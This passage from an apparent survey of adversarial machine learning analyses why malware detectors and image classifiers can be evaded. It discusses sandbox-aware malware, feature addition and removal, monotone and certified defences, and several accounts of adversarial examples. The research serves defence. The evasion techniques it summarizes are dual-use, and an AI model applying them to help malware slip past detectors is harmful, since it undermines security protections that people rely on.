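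A defender can also record what a file does when it runs, as the sandbox does in EvadeML. Malware cannot drop the action it exists to perform, so that action is conserved almost by definition. But the defender can record the action only if it happens during monitoring, and Gimenez and colleagues point out that malware can check for a monitoring environment before acting.

A sandbox can miss much of what malware does. While preparing EvadeML, Xu and colleagues had 9,688 malicious PDFs whose code called network functions. They opened these files in a sandbox with one version of Adobe Reader and observed network activity in only 1,414, or 15%. They attribute the gap to the imperfect simulated network and to malware that may detect sandboxes. A commercial system could try more software versions and wait longer, but each file would take more computing time. Observed behaviour can also be legitimate,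 because ordinary programs download files too.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

A monotone classifier makes some imitation pointless without new features. Its decision function obeys the rule

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then g(x) ≤ g(x′).

If a linear classifier has no negative weights, adding content can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Malware that the detector catches therefore stays caught no matter what or how much the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows the classifier.

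The guarantee also requires monotone features, meaning features that no change available to the attacker can lower. Counts meet this requirement if the attacker can only add to the file. Proportions, such as the share of the file that EMBER records for each byte value, fall when the attacker adds other bytes. This is why the monotone trees in the first row of the table resisted no more attacks than the ordinary trees.

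In the two-keyword example, the monotone detector g(x) = a − 1.5 flags every file with at least two scripts. It catches file A no matter how many /PageLayout keywords the sender adds, and unlike the rectangle from the discussion of enclosure, it accepts a harmless document with twelve such keywords. The drawback is that it also accepts file B, which has one script, even before the attacker changes anything.

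A monotone detector that caught file B would also flag the ordinary document with one script and five formatting keywords, because that document has at least as much of every feature as file B. In general, if φ(b) ≥ φ(z), any monotone detector that catches z also flags b. The same condition makes it possible to imitate b by adding content to z, so the detector prevents this evasion by wrongly flagging b from the start.

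As an invented example, suppose that half of all files are malicious, and that 20% of malicious files and 50% of legitimate files contain exactly one script.

| Classifier | Error before the attack | Error after one-script malware copies legitimate files |
|---|---|---|
| Best for unaltered files | 0% | 10% |
| Monotone, flags two or more scripts | 10% | 10% |

The lowest error any classifier can reach after the attack is 10%, so the feature vulnerability is 10 percentage points. Yet the monotone detector's error does not rise. In the formula for a real learner, the detector's excess error before the attack exactly cancels the feature vulnerability.

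An attacker success rate of zero therefore does not show that the features are sound. Changing the decision function removed the learning vulnerability, since file A can no longer reach a blind spot that the detector accepts, but it did not help the detector distinguish file B from the document it could copy. An evaluation that counts only malware caught before the attack will miss this problem because it excludes file B.

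Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector whose "malicious" label no allowed change can reverse is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. For example, the label itself can be the new feature, written as 0 for legitimate and 1 for malicious. If no allowed change can turn a 1 into a 0, this feature is monotone, and so is a classifier that repeats it. The result does not help in finding a good detector.

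Their practical method, ERDALT, tries to learn the processing step from examples of attacks. Suppose attackers can replace the Windows function CreateFile with CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the count of CreateFile and raises the count of CreateFileEx, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT trains a layer to form weighted sums like this one, with a penalty whenever a known attack lowers one of them, and passes the sums to a monotone neural network.

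ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of attacks, compared with 87.4% and 71.5% for the monotone network without the added layer. But boosted trees given ordinary adversarial training on the same examples resisted about 95% of attacks, with an AUC of 97.6%. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every kind of change that attackers can make and each kind shifts the features in a fixed way, so in practice ERDALT, like adversarial training, depends on anticipating the attack.

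### What monotone detectors cost

Herzog and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance over the last 30 months. Their simulated attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. They used the known effects of these pieces on the features instead of building a new app for each attack.

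In the strongest attack, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. At least 95.7% of the malware that each ordinary detector had caught then evaded it, except for one detector, where 64.4% did. Even Sec-SVM, which spreads its weight over many features, failed completely against this attack. No attack evaded a monotone detector.

The table shows the loss in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. The figures are for unaltered apps.

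| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The monotone version of their own design is called MalSets. It keeps more of its accuracy because of how it combines evidence. An ordinary neural network starts by adding up contributions from all the features in an app, so a hundred harmless ones can cancel a few suspicious ones. MalSets passes each feature separately through a small network that turns it into a list of 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it then keeps only the largest value found among all the features:

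r(S ∪ o) = max{r(S), r(o)} ≥ r(S).

Here S is the set of features in the app, o is the set the attacker adds, and r is the resulting list. The last step multiplies each entry by a non-negative weight and sums the products. Only this step needs a constraint, whereas a conventional network needs non-negative weights in every layer.

MalSets also reads every feature as text, so it can use strings that did not exist when it was trained. The standard method keeps the 10,000 most useful features from the training year, which cover a median of about 28% of an app's features. Reading all of an app's features raised the monotone version's F1 score from 35.0 to 38.4, but a fixed list of 100,000 did equally well, at 38.6. The share of malware that could pass as benign by adding features fell from 14% to 3% between those two settings, apparently without improving detection. Most of the remaining errors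 therefore probably have other causes, such as changes in malware over time.

MalSets has a low F1 of 38.4 despite its evasion rate of zero, because it missed a good deal of malware even without an attack. The evasion rate covers only malware that it detected before the attack.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers adapt. On unaltered apps, the ordinary version of the same design scores almost 10 points higher than MalSets. When all malware was altered and the altered apps entered the monthly retraining, attackers evaded the ordinary version only 24.5% of the time, and its F1 was 36.7, just below that of MalSets. When the attacker also kept the altered apps from being selected for labelling, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3, while that of MalSets stayed at 38.4.

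None of this applies to an attacker who can remove or disguise suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues exclude such changes and say that removing malicious features without breaking the malware is an open problem. In PDF files, EvadeML deleted objects from working malware, and the coded keywords hid scripts from a detector. A monotone detector would have lowered its score in both cases if it gave those features any weight.

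Certificates based on random smoothing cover removals as well as additions, but only up to a limited size. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply this method to Windows programs in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*. They divide 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. To classify a program, they make 50 copies of its feature vector. In each copy, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the other features. They then take a majority vote over the copies. A large enough majority is meant to certify that no change within a certain radius can reverse the result.

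The radius is the weak point for malware because attackers don't have to keep their changes small to escape notice, as they do with images. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, and padding is easy to add. Zeroing a fifth of the groups also leaves any given group visible in about 80% of the copies, so an unlimited change to a single group could affect most of the votes, and the vote count alone cannot rule out that it reverses them. A monotone detector protects against additions of any size, but not against an attacker who can lower the features it relies on.

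## Does the distinction hold when a network learns its own features?

People chose the features for the malware detectors, so it is clear where the representation ends and the classifier begins. A deep network has no such boundary. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and training adjusts all the layers together. The last layer usually works as a linear classifier, so its input is the obvious choice for the features, but an analyst could equally treat the output of any earlier layer as the features and the later layers as the classifier.

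### The diagnosis depends on the layer

Splitting a network at some layer gives f(x) = c(φ(x)), where φ is the part up to that layer and c is the rest. Faults in φ count towards the feature vulnerability and faults in c towards the learning vulnerability, so the diagnosis depends on where the network is split.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and a network labels every image correctly. An attacker then slightly alters every cat image so that the network labels it a dog, and its error rate rises from 0 to 50%. The table divides this rise in three ways, using invented numbers.

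| Layer treated as the features | Altered cats that match dogs there | Feature vulnerability | Learning vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | none | 0 | 50 points |
| Last layer before the classifier | half | 25 points | 25 points |
| Predicted label | all | 50 points | 0 |

The images, attack and network are the same in every row; only the split between features and classifier changes. When the features are the raw pixels, a person can still see a cat in the altered image, so a better classifier could too. Splitting at the predicted label leaves the classifier with only the word "dog". Later layers can discard differences between images but cannot restore them, so moving the split towards the output can raise the lowest error any classifier could reach on the altered images, but cannot lower it.

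The distinction is useful if the part of the network that the defender cannot change counts as the feature representation and the rest counts as the learning algorithm. In their study of the iCub robot, Melis and colleagues count only the small classifier on top of the pretrained network as the classification algorithm, because the robot never retrains the network. For the laboratory that trained the network, a fault in it would be a fault of learning. The bounds for fixed feature extractors also depend on where the split is made.

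### A robot that takes detergent for a cup

The iCub's camera produces colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, each made up of 49,152 numbers. The pretrained network reduces each image to 4,096 features. For each object the robot can recognise, a support vector machine turns these features into a score, and the robot chooses the object with the highest score.

Melis and colleagues used about 20,000 images of 28 objects, with four objects from each of seven types, such as cups and plates. They also tested an easier set with one object of each type. The attack experiments used 100 images per object and compared a linear support vector machine, one with an RBF kernel, and an RBF version that could leave an image unclassified.

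The attack extends the 2013 gradient attack to many classes. If f_k is the score for object k, the attacker works with

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max over l ≠ k of f_l(x).

An attacker who wants any error sets k to the true object and lowers Ω, while one who wants the robot to name a particular wrong object sets k to that object and raises Ω. The search changes pixels, but the support vector machines take only features as input, so the search multiplies the slope of the score with respect to each feature by the slope of that feature with respect to each pixel. The attacker limits the total ℓ₂ change and can leave chosen pixels alone. In one example, the search changed only the label on a detergent bottle, as a sticker would.

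The version that can refuse to classify an image accepts the highest-scoring object only if its score is above zero. An image far from every known object in feature space gets no positive score, so the robot can ask its human teacher instead. This rule encloses the known objects in 28 regions instead of one.

As the budget grew, the linear and ordinary RBF classifiers lost accuracy at about the same rate. The RBF classifier with rejection lost accuracy more slowly in most tests, and at small budgets its accuracy rose. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images land in blind spots, where the classifier can recognise them as abnormal, while images altered more move into another object's region and the robot accepts them. A stricter threshold, which made each object's classifier miss 5% more of its own genuine images, improved security considerably but caused more errors on ordinary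 images.

At the larger budgets, the altered detergent bottle has nearly the same 4,096 features as a cup but still looks like detergent. By the definition used for malware, this is mimicry in the learned features but not in the image, because a person or a better network could tell the two apart from the pixels. The network discarded information that was present in the input, much as a parser discards the sign of a script when it misses a coded keyword. No classifier that receives only the 4,096 numbers can recover that information, so the vulnerability comes from the learned mapping from pixels to features.

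A measurement of how the mapping stretches distances supports this. Melis and colleagues changed each training image by an ℓ₂ distance of 10, once in a random direction and once in the attack's direction. The random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average and the attacks by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend training the network so that small changes to an image cause only small changes to its features.

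The evidence for a complete match is less direct. The researchers inferred it from rejection failing at larger budgets. They did not report how far apart the objects lie in feature space, so a shift of 2.386 doesn't show whether an image reached another object's region. Applying the retraining test to altered images and genuine images of the target object would be more conclusive. The results also don't cover an attacker who tailors the attack to the rejection rule.

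### Predictive patterns that break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), the best-known account of why deep networks are vulnerable, defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. These features are patterns in the data, and calling them patterns avoids confusion with the other sense of "features", the list of numbers that a particular classifier receives.

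With two classes labelled y = ±1 and f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a pattern f is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if it stays useful under the worst allowed change δ:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A fragile pattern, which Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature, is useful but not robustly useful. The earlier example with 17 Gaussian features contains both robust and non-robust features. If the attacker can shift every feature by 0.5, the average of y·f, ignoring the scaling, falls from 1.5 to 1.0 for the strong feature and from 0.4 to −0.1 for each of the sixteen weak ones. Ordinary training rewards the use of any useful pattern, including fragile ones.

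To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on deliberately mislabelled images:

1. Take a training image and choose a wrong class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to the wrong class.
3. Label the altered image with that wrong class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

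| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, the labels followed a fixed rule. If every altered dog was labeled "frog", for example, a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. The new network often classified real images correctly, so it must have learned from the slight changes, and those changes must resemble something that real frogs have.

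In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to keep only robust patterns. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network gave both the same internal features. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way was fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network had almost no robustness.

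Ilyas and colleagues blame the data and a training objective that does not distinguish fragile patterns from robust ones. If the pixels are the features, most of the damage is still learning vulnerability rather than feature vulnerability, because a decision function that ignores the fragile patterns would remove the errors. Fragile patterns explain why training chooses a vulnerable function, but they do not rule out a better one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-class problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, but standard training finds a fragile one.

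The account would be undermined if the new networks had learned from faint visible cues instead. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust patterns could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This objection applies less to the fixed-rule version because its robust patterns point to the wrong answer.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the definition of usefulness and proposes that a useful pattern should help networks trained in different ways, not only the supervised classifiers in the original experiments. If a pattern is predictive only for networks trained in one way, the training method is partly responsible for the vulnerability that Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the data.

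### Errors that belong to a single network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also succeed without any predictive pattern. A standard attack on a network f raises its confidence in a target class t. Nakkiran also required ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, to keep recognising the true class y:

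minimise L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

L is the loss, which is high when a network gives the stated class little probability. The result is an image that fools f but not the others. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
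|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Designed to fool only one network | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The last column shows the experiment repeated with a fixed rule for choosing the wrong labels. A new network trained on the second kind of attack learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels and nothing about the correct classes, so its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing.

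Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no weakness for an attacker to exploit. Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values near −1 and +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so this is a nearly pure case of learning vulnerability, caused by overfitting.

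In a response published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accept these examples and say they never meant fragile patterns to be the only cause. They claim that fixing such errors would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also point out that the images that failed to fool new networks were the same ones those networks learned nothing from, as their theory predicts.

How often each weakness matters was still unknown. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured it by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They took the distance between the copies' average outputs for the original and altered images, then divided it by the typical distance between outputs for real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration changed the copies' output about as much as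 a real change of class would, so it probably used patterns in the data. A score near 0 means that the alteration fooled only the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug.

The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
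|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

In the ordinary network, bugs made up most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. Bugs made up a high share of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, but far fewer attacks on it succeeded. At 5/255, it still classified 78.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

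These shares cover only the flaws that a standard attack finds in the network. At 8/255, Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images without fooling the other networks, so many bugs remain at a budget where Crawford and colleagues found almost none. A defender who trained the network to ignore fragile patterns might encounter more of these bugs.

The two weaknesses also respond to different fixes. Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs but did not make fragile patterns harder to manipulate. The average ℓ₂ change needed to manipulate the patterns was 0.38 with or without it, and 1.61 after adversarial training. Bugs were also unstable. Slight flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label in 86% of images made to fool one network alone, whereas 95% of standard attack images kept the wrong label after the same changes.

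Crawford and colleagues therefore attribute the bugs to training and the rest to predictive patterns in the data. In their measure, they assume that whatever independently trained copies share comes from the data. But the copies also share an architecture and a training method, which could give them all the same weakness, and the measure would then count that weakness as a pattern in the data. If a network with a quite different design learned nothing from high-scoring images, that would be evidence against the division.

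Crawford and colleagues also recreated the robust training set, and their results weaken the idea that data alone determine which patterns a network uses. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255, while a network trained normally on the supposedly robust images kept only 2.0%. Most successful attacks on the second network used fragile patterns, even though the training set was built to exclude them. They conclude that the patterns a network uses depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset.

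### Too many features in too few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to the representation. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. The layer's output is roughly the sum of aᵢfᵢ over all features, where fᵢ is the direction that represents feature i and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so if the layer stores more than n features, some of their directions overlap. Activating feature i then also slightly activates any feature j whose direction overlaps with it, by aᵢ times the overlap.

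On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to suppress it. But an attacker can make it add up by raising many features slightly. Suppose a hundred features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1. Each contributes only 0.01 to the target, but together they contribute 1, as if the target feature were fully present. The same thing can happen at the next layer. The features the attacker raises don't have to be related to the target class, which would explain why the changes look like noise.

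Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because these networks use more superposition when features are rare. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

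They could not control superposition in a full-sized image network, so for a ResNet18, a common image classifier, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a layer's output using only a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks, which suggests less superposition. In an ordinary network's last stage, a strong iterative attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

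On this account, the fault lies in the representation. Superposition lets a network store more than it otherwise could, so repairing the fault may reduce how much the network can store. The experiments show that adversarial training is associated with less superposition in real networks, but not that reducing superposition would make them robust. If someone reduced superposition directly and the network stayed equally vulnerable, the account would lose most of its support. Gorton and Lewis found small networks with the same amount of superposition but different robustness, so the amount alone cannot fully explain robustness.

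Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame training all the layers together. They trained one layer at a time instead, with the loss

|d_F/d_B − α| + β × classification loss,

where d_F measures the distances between images of different classes at that layer, d_B measures those within classes, and α is a target slightly above 1. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units reached about the same accuracy as ordinary training on handwritten digits and grey-scale CIFAR-10, and lost it more slowly under attack.

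However, the attacks were a one-step gradient attack and random noise. The network's units can flatten the gradient, as the neural network's units did in the 2013 PDF tests. If an iterative attack that works around flat gradients removed the advantage, these results would give no reason to blame joint training.

### On and off the data manifold

Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, near a surface called the data manifold that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the manifold might tilt a letter or thicken its strokes, but no real process would generate the images that lie off it.

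Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked whether adversarial examples stay on this surface. They knew the surface exactly for one dataset because they had generated its images from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. The closest point on the surface to an altered image was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image off the surface almost at a right angle. In malware terms, these are pixel-level blind-spot evasions.

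This is consistent with the iCub study, because the same altered picture can lie off the data manifold in pixel space and still have later-layer features that match those of another object.

Stutz and colleagues then searched along the surface by changing the code given to a decoder instead of the pixels, the same approach as in the attack on tabular data. The resulting adversarial examples were harder to find but did exist. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. To count, the altered image x̃ had to keep its true class y:

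f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

If y is still the most probable class, the Bayes classifier on pixels labels the image correctly, so the error is learning vulnerability rather than mimicry, even though the image is far from a blind spot. Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as ordinary generalisation errors and found that training on them improved accuracy on normal test images.

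Their results therefore count against the idea that all adversarial examples come from empty regions, but still suggest that the vulnerability comes from the learner. For real images they had to approximate the manifold, and the approximation was clearly limited in quality for CelebA's photographs of faces. An example that seemed to lie on the manifold could be slightly off it, or its true class could have changed. Many such cases would weaken the finding for real images, although the test with generated letters does not have the first problem.

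### How much of image space one class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and define it as all x with p(class | x) > 0.9. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio

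(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and equals the number of pixel values if it is spread evenly over all of them.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. The ratio used to estimate dimension was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy and no robustness. It was about 10 for real images of one class, and another method of estimating dimension gave about 20. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, had ratios above 135,000 for larger images with 150,528 pixel values. The ratio was about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for real descriptions.

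If a class takes up almost every direction, no image can be far from it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's average radius. With D = 3,072, the distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when the ellipsoid fills every dimension. Two random points are about 512 apart on the same scale.

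Across 18 networks, ratios were lower in those with higher robust accuracy, and starting images had to move further in them to reach a class. Even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250. The few samples that people could recognise came from the classes with the lowest ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horses, dogs and deer were 140, 133 and 80, and the samples looked like those animals.

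The account attributes vulnerability to the regions that training produces, not to the data or the number of pixels, and so resembles the earlier argument for enclosure. A robust network with very high ratios would be evidence against it, and one network comes fairly close. It classified 43% of test images correctly under attack, although its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. The results from the 18 networks also don't establish causation, since adversarial training could lower the ratio and raise robustness separately. A better test would be to lower the ratio by some other means and see whether robustness increased.

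The high ratio may partly reflect how close the class region is to the search's starting points, so it may not be an independent explanation of that closeness. If a region is close to every starting point, the search barely moves, and the samples remain almost the random noise they started as. Random noise varies evenly in all directions, so the ratio will be high whatever the shape of the region further away. The variances reported for the ordinary network cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise.

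The comparison with real images is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything the network accepts as a cat with photographs of cats, not with everything a person would accept as a cat. That would include slightly noisy pictures, and noise can vary in every direction.

### Larger images and fixed encoders

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested 192 networks and found that attacks need less change per pixel on larger images. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes to vary the number of pixels without changing the subject. On each of three datasets, they trained four types of network at each size, either without a defence or with adversarial training, JPEG compression or noise removal.

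They then compared the most robust network at each image size. As images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell about sixfold on photographs of food and more than twentyfold on AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator. The total squared change still rose, by factors of about 7 and 1.7, because the larger images have about 39 times as many pixels. In some undefended networks, the total also fell. At the larger size, an undefended ResNet50 on the AI-generated images needed 132 times less squared change per pixel and about 70% less in total.

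The reason the networks make more errors under attack on larger images is still unknown. Larger images might bring the classes closer together relative to the largest change the attacker can make, or the networks might make worse use of the extra pixels. The data would be an unlikely cause if lower bounds on any classifier's error stayed near zero as the images grew, but training would explain little of the increase if those bounds rose as fast as the networks' errors.

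Like the iCub's system, the study's CLIP classifiers had a fixed pretrained encoder with a small trainable classifier on top, while the other three types of network were trainable throughout. If the encoder also stayed fixed during adversarial training, the comparison shows how much retraining only the classifier on top can achieve. On food images of 64 × 64 pixels, adversarial training raised the change an attacker needed by a factor of 1.6 for CLIP and by factors of 3.4 to 23 for the other networks. This fits the conclusion of Melis and colleagues that a new classifier cannot make up for a vulnerable representation.

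On the AI-generated images, however, CLIP gained the most, by a factor of 20 compared with 5 to 10 for the others. It was still the easiest to fool, but the fixed encoder had evidently kept enough information for a better classifier to use. How much a defender can gain without retraining the whole network therefore depends on the task as well as the network.
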